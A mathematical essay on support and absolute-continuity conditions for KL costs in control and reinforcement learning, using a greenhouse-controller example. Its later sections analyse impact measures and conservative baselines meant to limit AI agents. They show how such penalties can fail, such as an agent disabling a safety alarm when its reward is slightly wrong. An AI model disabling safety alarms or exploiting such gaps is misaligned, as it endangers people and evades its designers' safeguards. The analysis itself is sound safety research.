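# Support and absolute-continuity requirements on the reference dynamics of KL costs

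## What a KL cost charges an agent for

A KL cost penalizes an agent for behaving differently from a reference, which assigns a probability to each thing the agent might do or each state the world might enter next. The reference usually describes what would happen if the agent left things alone or kept to its habits. The agent may depart from the reference to earn more reward, but the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Control engineers use the KL cost because it makes a hard class of planning problems easy to solve. In the study of bounded rationality, which concerns decisions by agents with limited time or computing power, the same formula represents the effort of deciding.

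A great deal then hangs on the reference, since the charge is finite only for behaviour to which the reference gives some probability.

### States, actions and policies

Suppose an agent is a program that runs a greenhouse. The state x is everything that affects what happens next, such as the temperature, the humidity and whether the gas heater is leaking. In each state the agent can wait, open a vent, call the gardener, shut the gas valve or disable the alarm. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state x' given the current state and action. The states, actions and transition probabilities, together with a reward or cost for each step, form a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of acting over time.

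Solving an MDP requires accounting for future costs as well as the immediate one. The standard way to do this is to use the cost-to-go v(x), the expected total cost from state x onward if the agent acts optimally. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which v(x) is the minimum, over all available actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected v at the next state. This minimum generally has no closed form, so a computer has to search over the actions in every state repeatedly.

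### KL divergence in nats

Write p for the reference probabilities and u for the probabilities the agent actually brings about. Then

KL(u‖p) = Σ u(x) · log( u(x) / p(x) ),

the average, under u, of the log of how much more likely the agent has made each outcome. With natural logarithms the answer comes out in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

If an agent biases a fair coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27, then p is 0.5 for each side, and u is 0.27 for heads and 0.73 for tails. Heads contributes 0.27 × log(0.27/0.5) = −0.166 and tails contributes 0.73 × log(0.73/0.5) = 0.276, for a total of 0.110 nats. Single terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when u and p are the same. Forcing tails every time has a KL cost of log 2, or 0.693 nats.

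The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the coin example gives 0.119, which is a small difference, but the difference can be enormous when some probabilities are near zero. A KL cost in the sense used here always averages under the agent's own behaviour, so the cost comes from what the agent does and not directly from what it leaves undone.

### Todorov's control problem

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, drops the list of actions altogether and lets the agent choose the next-state probabilities u(x'|x) directly. Without some charge this would be a silly problem. As Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, point out, the agent would simply send the world to the cheapest state. So each step costs

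q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ),

where q(x) is any cost at all for being in state x, and p is the "passive dynamics", the way the system moves when nobody controls it. The agent may choose any u it likes, provided u is zero wherever p is zero.

The minimum over u now has an exact solution, which Todorov derives in the supplementary notes to *Efficient computation of optimal actions*. The part of the Bellman equation that depends on u is KL(u‖p) plus the expected cost-to-go. Both are averages under u, so they merge into one:

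E_u [ log( u(x'|x) / ( p(x'|x) · exp(−v(x')) ) ) ].

This looks like another KL divergence, except that p·exp(−v) does not sum to one. Call its sum G(x) = Σ p(x'|x)·exp(−v(x')), and divide by it. The expression becomes −log G(x) plus a true KL divergence between u and the rescaled p·exp(−v). The agent has no influence over G(x), and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments agree. Hence the optimal choice:

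u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) · exp(−v(x')) / G(x).

The agent multiplies each state's probability under the reference by a weight that is larger when the state's cost-to-go is lower. A state that the reference seldom reaches therefore needs a much lower cost-to-go than other states before the agent will go there often.

Putting u* back into the Bellman equation leaves v(x) = q(x) − log G(x). Now write z(x) = exp(−v(x)) and exponentiate:

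z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x'|x) · z(x').

The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear in the unknown z. A linear solver can solve it in one pass, which Todorov compares to half a step of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. On a map of the internet with 190,914 routers, the linear method found shortest-path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming, and rounding its results gave the exact lengths.

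In the same paper's coin example, heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 on average, while forcing tails incurs a KL cost of 0.693 nats. The formula for u* gives heads a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1) = 0.27, at a total cost of 0.38. The agent doesn't reduce this probability further because the added KL cost would exceed the savings from fewer heads.

Three years earlier, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* had described the charge in terms of payments. Before each transition, the controller sets a price of log(u/p) for each possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. For the biased coin, it pays 0.378 if the coin lands tails and collects 0.616 if it lands heads. The KL divergence is the expected payment, 0.110.

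These formulas treat one nat as one unit of state cost. Multiplying the KL cost by a weight λ, which converts nats into units of reward, only replaces v and q with v/λ and q/λ.

### Choosing actions instead of next states

The greenhouse program cannot choose the next state of the greenhouse. It chooses actions, and a KL cost can fall on those. Let r(a) be the reward for action a, including whatever future reward the action leads to. The agent picks π to maximise

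Σ π(a)·r(a) − λ·KL(π‖p),

and the same argument as before gives

π(a) = p(a)·exp(r(a)/λ) / Σ p(b)·exp(r(b)/λ).

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, write this with β in place of 1/λ and treat β as the agent's resources. As β approaches zero, the agent has no resources left and acts as the reference does. With increasing β, it settles on the best action to which the reference gives nonzero probability. The maximum expected reward minus KL cost is λ·log Σ p(a)·exp(r(a)/λ).

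We will use two references for the greenhouse. The logged reference consists of the frequencies in the owner's log of how an earlier controller behaved. The no-op ("no operation") reference always waits.

| Action | Logged reference | No-op reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.97 | 1 |
| Open a vent | 0.0299 | 0 |
| Call the gardener | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Shut the gas valve | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the alarm | 0 | 0 |

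Shutting the valve is useful when there is a leak, while disabling the alarm is harmful. The earlier controller never did either, so both actions have probability zero under it, and the KL cost does not distinguish between them.

Suppose that on a hot afternoon, opening a vent is worth 5 units of reward and every other action is worth nothing. With the logged reference and λ = 1, the agent opens a vent with probability 0.82, up from about 0.03. Its expected reward is 4.10 and its KL cost is 2.42, for a net gain of 1.69. The probability of opening a vent falls to 0.08 at λ = 5 and exceeds 0.99 at λ = 0.5.

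A KL cost on actions is closely related to a KL cost on next states, but the two can differ. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) works through a case in which the agent changes only its action probabilities and the world's response to each action stays the same. The world's part of the log-ratio cancels, so the KL divergence over actions and outcomes together reduces to the divergence over actions. Todorov's cost applies only to next states. If every action leads to a different next state, the two costs are equal. If two actions have identical effects, swapping one for the other adds nothing to Todorov's cost but may add to the cost on actions.

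### Reasons for charging deviation

Tractability is a good reason for an engineer to use a KL cost, but it doesn't explain why deviation should be penalised. Todorov justifies the penalty physically. In a continuous system with Gaussian noise of size σ, the KL cost per unit of time equals the squared control signal divided by 2σ², which is the familiar energy cost of pushing on something. The KL cost for a discrete agent generalises that idea of effort. The analogy with energy is rather weak in a greenhouse, where opening a vent and waiting both take a few bytes of instruction.

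A KL cost can also be read as a penalty on optimisation power. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes to measure how strongly a process steers the world by how improbable its success would have been without it. Outcomes are ranked by preference, and the score is the negative log of the probability of doing at least as well with no optimiser present. If that probability is 1/1024, the score is 10 bits, or 6.93 nats.

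The link to KL is exact in one simple case. Let T be a set of good outcomes with reference probability p(T), and suppose an agent is certain to land in T. The KL cost is lowest when the agent keeps the reference's relative probabilities inside T and gives outcomes outside T zero probability. Every outcome in T then becomes 1/p(T) times as likely, and the KL cost is −log p(T), which is Yudkowsky's figure in nats. So an agent limited to a KL cost of K nats cannot reliably land in a set whose reference probability is below exp(−K).

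An agent can incur a high KL cost without exerting much optimisation power. Always taking a pointless action costs as much as always taking a useful one, if the two are equally rare under the reference dynamics. A KL budget therefore limits optimisation power but does not measure it, since part of the cost penalises actions only for being unusual.

The most mathematically developed interpretation is Ortega and Braun's, in which a KL cost charges an agent for using limited processing resources. They treat deciding as narrowing down a set of possibilities and place three requirements on the cost of doing so. The cost should depend only on p, the probability of the smaller set given the larger one. It should be higher for rarer sets. It should also have the same total whether the decision is made in stages or all at once, so that cutting the options to a tenth, and then to a tenth of those,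 has the same cost as cutting them directly to a hundredth. Since probabilities multiply across stages while costs add, the cost must be −log p, up to a constant factor. The average cost of moving from the reference to a new policy is then the KL divergence. In a physical version of this argument, compressing a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p.

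Ortega and Braun also relate β to search. In their example, an agent draws balls numbered from 1 to 10 from an urn and keeps the highest number. More draws give a better result, but with diminishing returns, so at a cost of 0.02 per draw it is best to stop after about 35 draws. β corresponds to the number of draws and the reference to the urn, so an option outside the reference's support is never drawn.

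It is less clear how well this describes real computing effort. Gottwald and Braun agree that additivity sets KL apart from other measures of uncertainty, but they list several problems. The cost depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, not on the process in between. It doesn't capture trade-offs between memory and time or power. And an agent that calculated the best trade-off between reward and effort would face a new problem that might be harder than the original and would need its own effort cost, and so on without end. They therefore treat the formula as an "as if" description of behaviour, with no claim about the mechanism.

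In the greenhouse, a rule that shuts the valve when a leak sensor trips is one line of code and takes almost no deliberation to follow. But the KL cost of following it depends only on how often the reference shuts the valve.

Researchers nonetheless use KL costs for several purposes. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* takes the movements of a naive mouse, which does not know where the platform is, as the default, and measures the complexity of a trained mouse's behaviour by its divergence from them. *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown* (2026) proposes KL from a habitual policy as one candidate for the cost of mental control. The alternative it considers is accumulated effort against drift, and it leaves the choice between them to data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training models from people's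 judgements, describes KL from a reference model as the most popular way, as of 2026, to keep optimisation of language models from producing repeated text or sudden changes of language. This penalty is used because the reward may be unreliable, and has little to do with effort.

### Why inaction looks like the natural reference

Each of these readings needs a zero point, and doing nothing is the obvious candidate. An agent that makes no effort, or exerts no optimisation power, does nothing. Using inaction as the reference also requires no data, and it makes the KL cost easy to interpret, because if waiting adds nothing to the cost, every nat comes from something the agent did.

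The control literature seems to support the choice, though the uncontrolled systems it describes still move randomly. Todorov defines the passive dynamics as the system's behaviour "in the absence of controls", and Dvijotham and Todorov describe it as the system left to itself. Todorov usually takes these dynamics to be a random walk or a diffusion. In one of his examples, a machine with 100 levels of wear can move without any control to any of 18 levels at the next step, or fewer near the ends of the scale. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) make it a condition of the whole method that anything the controller can accomplish could also happen by chance, however small the probability.

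When an agent chooses from a list of discrete actions, "do nothing" is one of those actions, and a reference that always picks it gives every other action zero probability. Weather may still change the temperature of an unattended greenhouse, but it will not shut the gas valve. The no-op reference in the table keeps the name of Todorov's passive dynamics but lacks their noise, so every action other than waiting has an infinite KL cost.

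## Support, absolute continuity and finite cost

Whether a KL cost is finite depends on how the formula treats zeros. Each outcome x adds u(x)·log(u(x)/p(x)) to the total. This term is undefined in ordinary arithmetic when either probability is zero, so mathematicians set its value by convention. If u(x) = 0, the term is 0, even when p(x) is also 0, because t·log t goes to zero as t does. If u(x) > 0 and p(x) = 0, the term is +∞, because log(u(x)/s) grows without limit as s shrinks to zero. The KL cost is therefore infinite if the agent gives any positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference.

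Absolute continuity rules out the infinite terms. In a discrete problem, u is absolutely continuous with respect to p, written u ≪ p, if u(x) = 0 wherever p(x) = 0, which means the support of u lies inside the support of p. Under the logged reference for the greenhouse, this allows any mixture of waiting, opening a vent and calling the gardener, but no other action.

Every exact value of a continuous quantity may have probability zero, so the general definition uses events rather than single outcomes. It says that u ≪ p if every event with probability zero under p also has probability zero under u. In that case u has a density du/dp with respect to p, which replaces the ratio u(x)/p(x), and the KL cost is the average of log(du/dp) under u.

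Suppose the heater setting is uniformly distributed between 15 and 25 degrees under the reference. An agent that picks uniformly between 20 and 21 satisfies the condition, and its KL cost is log 10, or 2.30 nats. An agent that always picks exactly 20 violates the condition, because that setting has probability zero under the reference and one under the agent. Its cost is infinite, although 20 is well inside the reference's range.

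*Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (Garrabé and Russo, 2022) defines KL divergence only for pairs of distributions that satisfy the absolute-continuity condition. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets it to +∞ for all other pairs. With bounded rewards, both conventions lead an optimiser to the same solution, because copying the reference has zero KL divergence and any finite total is better than an infinite penalty.

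### When the condition is enough

A finite KL cost always requires absolute continuity, because the other terms cannot cancel an infinite one. With t = u(x)/p(x), each remaining term equals p(x)·t·log t, and t·log t never falls below −1/e, so the negative terms sum to at least −0.37 nats. *ReFORM* (2026), which presents a method for learning policies from recorded data, proves the same result for continuous actions by splitting the integral in two. The region where the reference has zero density contributes +∞, and the proof takes the rest to be finite. The rest could also be +∞, but the argument only requires that it not be −∞.

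On a finite set, absolute continuity is also sufficient for a finite KL cost, as Todorov proves in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. No probability exceeds 1, so log(u(x)/p(x)) is at most −log p(x). The KL cost is an average of these logs, so it can't exceed −log of the smallest nonzero reference probability. For the logged reference, this bound is −log 0.0001, or 9.21 nats, and the agent reaches it by calling the gardener every time. Todorov needed the bound for the shortest-path method. Because the control costs are bounded, they become negligible as the state cost for each step outside the goal grows, and the cost-to-go divided by that state cost approaches the length of the shortest path.

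The proof fails on an infinite set, which need not have a smallest nonzero probability. Say the reference opens the vent with probability 1/2 in each minute until it has opened it once. The first opening then falls in minute n with probability p(n) = 2^(−n). An agent draws the minute from u(n) = c/n² instead, where c = 6/π² ≈ 0.61 makes the probabilities sum to one. Both distributions give positive probability to every n = 1, 2, 3, ..., so the supports match exactly. But

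KL(u‖p) = Σ (c/n²)·( n·log 2 − 2·log n + log c ).

The second and third parts have finite sums. The first is c·log 2·Σ 1/n, a multiple of the harmonic series, which diverges. The total grows slowly, reaching 1.53 nats after a thousand terms and 4.43 after a million, so a program that truncated the sum would return a modest cost.

The KL cost is infinite because the agent's long delays make its average delay infinite. Each extra minute of delay halves the reference probability p(n) and so adds log 2 to −log p(n). For this reference, the KL cost is finite exactly when the average delay is finite. Capping the delay at any fixed number of minutes leaves finitely many possible delays, which makes the cost finite.

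Unlimited time can cause a similar failure even when each step has only two outcomes. The agent that biases a fair coin to 0.27 heads incurs a KL cost of 0.110 nats per toss. The long-run share of heads is 27% with probability one under the agent and with probability zero under the reference. The agent's distribution over endless sequences is therefore not absolutely continuous with respect to the reference's, though its distribution over each toss is, and the total cost is infinite. Control problems avoid an infinite cost by ending at a goal, discounting later steps or averaging the cost over steps.

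### Equal support, bounded ratios and the reversed divergence

Equal support is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finite KL cost. An agent that always waits never takes two of the logged reference's actions, but its cost is only −log 0.97, or 0.03 nats. In the vent-timing example, the supports match but the cost is infinite. Even when the cost is finite, equal support does not bound it. *ReFORM* shows this with two normal distributions of variance 1 and means 0 and μ. The KL cost is μ²/2, so shifting the mean by 10 gives a cost of 50 nats.

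A bounded ratio is a stronger condition than absolute continuity. If u(x)/p(x) never exceeds some number C, the KL cost is at most log C. Absolute continuity guarantees that such a C exists on a finite set, but it may not exist on an infinite one. For example, the two normal distributions have a finite KL cost but an unbounded ratio. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, use C to measure how well data collected by the reference cover another policy. At C = 10,000 the KL cost is at most 9.21 nats, but the sample size in their guarantee for a finite table of situations and actions grows with C², much faster than the log C bound on the KL cost.

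If rewards lie between 0 and R, the formula for π(a) implies that the KL-optimal policy makes no action more than exp(R/λ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. On the hot afternoon in the greenhouse, this limit was 148, and the agent made opening a vent about 27 times as likely.

Swapping the arguments of the divergence also swaps the roles in the absolute-continuity condition. KL(p‖u) averages under the reference, so it is infinite if the agent gives zero probability to anything the reference does with positive probability, but it can be finite when the agent does something the reference never does. Machine-learning papers usually call KL(p‖u) the forward divergence and KL(u‖p) the reverse one.

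| Agent u and reference p | u ≪ p | Equal support | Bounded u/p | KL(u‖p) | KL(p‖u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits; logged reference | yes | no | yes | 0.03 | ∞ |
| Waits or shuts the valve, half the time each; no-op reference | no | no | no | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Normal with mean 3; normal with mean 0 | yes | yes | no | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| c/n²; 2^(−n) | yes | yes | no | ∞ | 0.13 |

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how easily the two conditions can be conflated. It separates a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones and proves that, for a given share of correct answers, either divergence is lowest when the model keeps the reference's relative probabilities within each group. The theorem covers both directions "under the required absolute-continuity conditions", but the two directions require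 opposite conditions. It also assumes that the reference's share of correct answers is strictly between 0 and 1. If that share were 0, giving any correct answer positive probability would make KL(u‖p) infinite.

Switching to KL(p‖u) would permit actions outside the reference's support, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, data collected by the reference never contain such actions. An agent that learns only from those data can't tell whether such an action is good, and with rewards between 0 and 1 and λ below 1, the best policy may depend on whether it is. The infinite cost of KL(u‖p) at least keeps the agent away from actions it has no evidence about.

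### Todorov's feasibility rule

Todorov restricts the controls to exclude transitions with zero reference probability, so he doesn't rely on the infinite cost to exclude them. In the 2006 formulation, the controller multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a number it chooses, so a probability of zero stays zero. Todorov's 2014 lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, define the feasible controls as those with u(x'|x) = 0 whenever p(x'|x) = 0. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which applies the same model to the brain, imposes this rule on an agent's decisions relative to its default policy.

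In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov explains that KL divergence is well defined only under the absolute-continuity rule, and adds that the rule also prevents the agent from jumping straight to a goal state or making any other physically impossible transition. The supplementary notes give only the goal states as the reason for the rule. Without it, Todorov's controller in a maze could move to the exit with probability one from anywhere. The two reasons are the same, since a jump to the exit is objectionable only when the exit isn't adjacent, which is when the reference dynamics give the jump zero probability and the KL divergence isn't well defined.

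An infinite KL cost for transitions with zero probability under the reference is appropriate if those are exactly the impossible transitions. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen, 2014) describes the uncontrolled dynamics this way. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a KL cost on actions. If the reference gives zero probability to shutting the gas valve, the cost rules out an action the agent could have taken.

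Todorov met a version of this problem when converting ordinary MDPs into the new form. The conversion requires all actions in a state to have the same possible next states. The grid-world example meets this requirement because each action reaches the intended cell with probability 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 over the remaining options. Where a next state is possible under some actions but not others, Todorov replaces the zeros with a small ε and rescales the probabilities. The 2006 paper still keeps the zeros of the uncontrolled system.

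### What a zero may record

Garrabé and Russo list several sources for the reference: passive dynamics, a designer's preferences about performance and safety, and estimates from example data. A zero in the passive dynamics may mean that an event is impossible, and a zero based on the designer's preferences may mean that it is prohibited. Zeros in example data are harder to interpret. The earlier greenhouse controller may have had no rule for shutting the valve, in which case the zero reflects only how that controller behaved and would remain in a longer log. Or it may have shut the valve so rarely that the log contains no instance of it.

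Suppose the log has 10,000 independent entries. If the controller shut the valve once in 10,000 steps on average, the log would contain no closures 37% of the time. A log with no closures therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only closure rates above about 0.0003. This bound implies a cost of at least 8.1 nats for always shutting the valve, whereas the KL formula gives an infinite cost if the rate is taken to be zero.

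Collecting more varied data helps only up to a point. Matsubara and colleagues learn the uncontrolled dynamics of simulated robots by driving them with random noise. With too little noise, the robot visits a small part of the state space, and the learned model is poor and assigns zero probability to some transitions that are possible. With too much noise, the model includes unrealistic transitions, some of which should have zero probability.

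Whether a KL cost is finite also depends on which distributions it compares. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) studies language models that fill in masked words one position at a time, with a separate policy choosing the next position. The reference policy may be deterministic and always choose the position where the model is most confident. A KL cost on the choice of position would then be infinite for any other choice. But the paper measures divergence between the finished texts. The model gives every word some probability at every position, so even a deterministic reference policy can produce any text, and the divergence is finite. Comparing final outcomes does not help in the greenhouse example, because the valve never shuts under the no-op reference.

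### Full support in recent theory

Much recent theory avoids these questions by assuming a reference with no zeros. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) requires the reference to give every available action positive probability. The optimal policy then also gives every available action positive probability, so the ratio C is finite only if the dataset covers all of these actions in every state that the optimal policy reaches.

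Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption, partly to simplify the presentation, and explain how to do without it. If the reference gives some actions zero probability, one can restrict the agent to the remaining actions, on which the reference has full support by definition. This restriction doesn't affect the mathematics, but in the greenhouse example it means the agent can no longer use the gas valve.

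*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026), which analyses web agents that reuse learned skills after a site has changed, makes a stronger support assumption, that the reference gives every action a probability of at least π_min > 0. Its bound on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable value, doesn't depend on π_min. This is because the paper measures regret against the KL-optimal policy, which is subject to the same KL cost and also gives little probability to the rare actions. In continuous problems, the choice of distribution can supply full support without a separate assumption. For example, the planner in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) draws actions from a normal distribution, which covers every action as long as its variance stays above zero.

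Other work lets the reference assign zero probability to some actions and restricts which policies the algorithm is compared with. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) guarantees performance only relative to policies within the reference's support whose KL cost stays below a set bound. Hong and colleagues allow any policy but measure regret against the KL-optimal one, which never takes an action that the reference never takes. If the reference never shuts the gas valve, an algorithm that leaves the gas leaking can still have zero regret by this measure.

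## Why a deterministic no-op reference makes every deviation infinitely expensive

Three premises are enough to show that a no-op reference forbids every deviation:

1. The agent pays λ·KL(u‖p) on its action probabilities, and λ is above zero.
2. The reference p gives waiting a probability of one.
3. The agent deviates, meaning that u gives some other action a probability δ above zero.

Taking an action other than the no-op with probability δ > 0 adds δ·log(δ/0) = +∞ to the KL cost, so the penalty is infinite for any positive λ, however small δ is. An agent that shuts the gas valve once in a billion steps has the same infinite cost as one that shuts it every time. If we estimated the first agent's cost by averaging log(u/p) over a million sampled actions, there would be a 99.9% chance of seeing no deviation, and the estimate would then be about zero.

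A plan to deviate from the no-op has infinite expected cost if there is any positive probability, however small, that the agent will carry it out. Suppose the agent plans to wait unless the gas leaks, and a leak has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The expected cost of the plan is a millionth of infinity, which is still infinite. Discounting later steps multiplies this cost by another positive number, so it remains infinite.

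### What is left of the optimal policy

The KL-optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to p(a)·exp(r(a)/λ). Since p(a) = 0 for everything except waiting, only the term for waiting is nonzero, and normalizing gives it a probability of one regardless of the rewards. The agent would wait whether shutting the valve were worth 5 units or 5 million. The maximum of expected reward minus KL cost, λ·log Σ p(a)·exp(r(a)/λ), likewise reduces to r(wait).

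If the passive dynamics lead from each state x to a single next state x', Todorov's linear equation similarly reduces to z(x) = exp(−q(x))·z(x'), or v(x) = q(x) + v(x'), so the cost-to-go is the sum of the state costs along the only path the passive dynamics allow. If that path never reaches a goal and each step costs at least some fixed positive amount, the sum is infinite. Todorov excludes this case by assuming that some goal is reachable from every state with positive probability. For problems without an end, Dvijotham and Todorov prove that a solution exists if the passive dynamics can get from any state to any other. Deterministic dynamics on a finite set can do that only if they run through all the states in a single loop.

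With most penalties, a designer can trade caution against reward by adjusting the weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalises AI agents for departing from a conservative baseline, which may be a no-op. It proves that, under mild conditions, there is a finite weight above which the agent always picks the baseline. Below that weight, the agent can still choose a sufficiently useful action. For a KL cost against a deterministic no-op reference, the threshold is zero. The agent takes the best action when λ = 0 and does nothing when λ is positive. A fixed KL budget in place of the penalty gives the same result, because doing nothing is the only policy that fits within any finite budget. Intermediate behaviour can appear if the reference has some noise to begin with and λ shrinks along with that noise.

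### References that become deterministic by accident

A designer can avoid the infinite cost by dropping the second premise and giving every other action a small probability under the reference. The cost is then finite, and its size depends on those probabilities. But a reference can also become deterministic unintentionally.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies references that a neural network learns from recordings of experts, including a simulated hand opening a door. For each state, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. In states far from the recordings, the variance collapses to nearly zero, so the KL cost, though still finite, can become large enough to overflow the computer's arithmetic. The penalty then ties the agent to the network's guess in states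 where the network had no examples.

### Charging next states instead of actions

The argument also relies on charging the agent for its actions. Todorov's cost falls on next states, and a noisy world can keep that cost finite even when the reference always waits. Suppose that on a cold night the greenhouse cools with probability 0.9 if the agent waits and 0.2 if it turns on the heater. Otherwise it stays warm. Always heating then costs

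0.2·log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8·log(0.8/0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats.

On actions, the same policy has an infinite cost.

Rewards also affect the agent's choice again. If a warm greenhouse gives a reward of 2 units and λ = 1, the agent's best policy is to turn on the heater about half the time. This keeps the greenhouse warm with probability 0.45, and the expected reward minus KL cost is 0.49. Always waiting would give 0.20, and always heating would give 0.24.

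The cost on next states never exceeds the cost on actions. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here the process is the greenhouse, which turns actions into next states. To see why the inequality holds, consider the action and the next state as a pair. As in Gottwald and Braun's case, the divergence over pairs equals the divergence over actions. It also splits into

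KL(next states) + average KL(action, given the next state),

where the average is over the next states the agent brings about. A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(next states) can't be larger than the whole.

In the heater example, the infinite part of the action cost comes entirely from the average over actions given the next state. If the greenhouse is warm, the heater was certainly off if the reference was in control, and certainly on if the agent was in control and always heats. A cost on next states omits this difference.

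The inequality doesn't guarantee a finite cost, because a state in which the gas valve is shut still has zero probability under the reference. Even heating has an infinite cost if the state records whether the heater is on, so the figure of 1.36 nats depends on describing the greenhouse by its temperature alone. By the same inequality, leaving details out of the description can lower the cost but never raise it. If the description omits the alarm, disabling the alarm has zero cost.

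*Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (Nishi, James and colleagues, 2017) applies Todorov's framework to driving. It notes that a system with deterministic passive dynamics remains deterministic under control, but describes the support condition as easy to meet in robotics, where noise is common. However, the noise has to affect every quantity that the controls affect. In the paper's model of a car merging onto a freeway, accelerating changes the car's speed relative to another car, and this relative speed is noisy. Accelerating also slightly changes the gap between the two cars within each time step, but the gap has no noise of its own. If the model is taken literally, the shifted gap has zero probability under the passive dynamics, so any acceleration has an infinite cost. The shift disappears as the time step shrinks, and the algorithm never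 encounters the infinite cost because it estimates the control cost from data.

### Reversing the divergence

Nishi and colleagues write the divergence the other way round, as KL(p‖u). In their model this makes no difference, because the two distributions are normal with the same covariance. With a no-op reference it makes a large difference. Only waiting has positive probability under p, so the reversed cost on actions is

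KL(p‖π) = −log π(wait).

Waiting once in a thousand steps costs 6.91 nats. The cost is infinite only if the agent never waits.

Suppose an action is worth R more than waiting, and the agent takes it with probability q. The agent maximises R·q + λ·log(1−q), which gives q = 1 − λ/R if R > λ and q = 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues solve this problem for R = 1. With R = 5 and λ = 1, the agent opens a vent 80% of the time on the hot afternoon in the greenhouse.

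The agent can now deviate, but the cost no longer depends on what it does when it isn't waiting. Opening a vent and disabling the alarm have the same cost, so all the probability not given to waiting goes to whichever action has the highest reward. If an error in the reward function made disabling the alarm worth 5.01, the agent would disable it about 80% of the time and never open a vent.

The reversed cost also makes the agent wait occasionally in an emergency. If shutting the valve during a leak is worth R = 1,000 units and λ = 1, the agent still waits on average once in a thousand steps. The average reward it loses by waiting is (λ/R)·R = λ, however large R is.

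Keeping probability on everything the reference does can be a drawback even with a less extreme reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two KL directions while training a small language model to reason about mathematics. KL(u‖p) worked better, and the paper suggests that KL(p‖u) kept the model's choices more random than was useful. The comparison doesn't test a no-op reference, because a language model gives every word some probability.

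Reversing the divergence may not get the agent to act at all if the agent is also averse to risk. Dvijotham and Todorov study a family of control problems in which a parameter α sets both the divergence and the attitude to risk. At α = 1, the agent chooses u to minimise

KL(p‖u) + log Σ u(x)·exp(v(x)).

If the reference always leads to one state w, the divergence is −log u(w). The sum is at least u(w)·exp(v(w)), so the total is at least v(w), which the agent achieves by always going to w. Other policies now have finite costs, but none does better than following the reference. Dvijotham and Todorov's general formula for the optimal policy also gives this policy, since at every α it multiplies the reference probability by exp(−v).

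### Inaction baselines in impact measures

An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world, meant to keep an AI from causing damage that its designers didn't think to forbid. Several use inaction as the baseline without giving every action an infinite penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world in which an AI is on with the world in which it never turned on. To give both worlds positive probability, they imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They consider KL divergence as a measure of impact but reject it because it is infinite. The AI is certainly on in one distribution and certainly off in the other, so the divergence is infinite in both directions.

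One of their alternatives describes each possible world by a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It leaves out variables that would directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity use. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, even if one of them is zero. Applied to the heater, with temperature as the only variable, this measure compares with the KL costs as follows:

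| How often the agent heats | KL(u‖p) on actions | KL(u‖p) on next states | KL(p‖u) on actions | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 1.36 | ∞ | 0.70 |
| Half the time | ∞ | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Once in a billion | ∞ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong and Levinstein still have to avoid a zero probability in one place. To let the AI send a message without being penalized for its contents, they compare worlds that contain the same message. This requires the message to be possible with the AI off, so they add a separate system that sends a random message.

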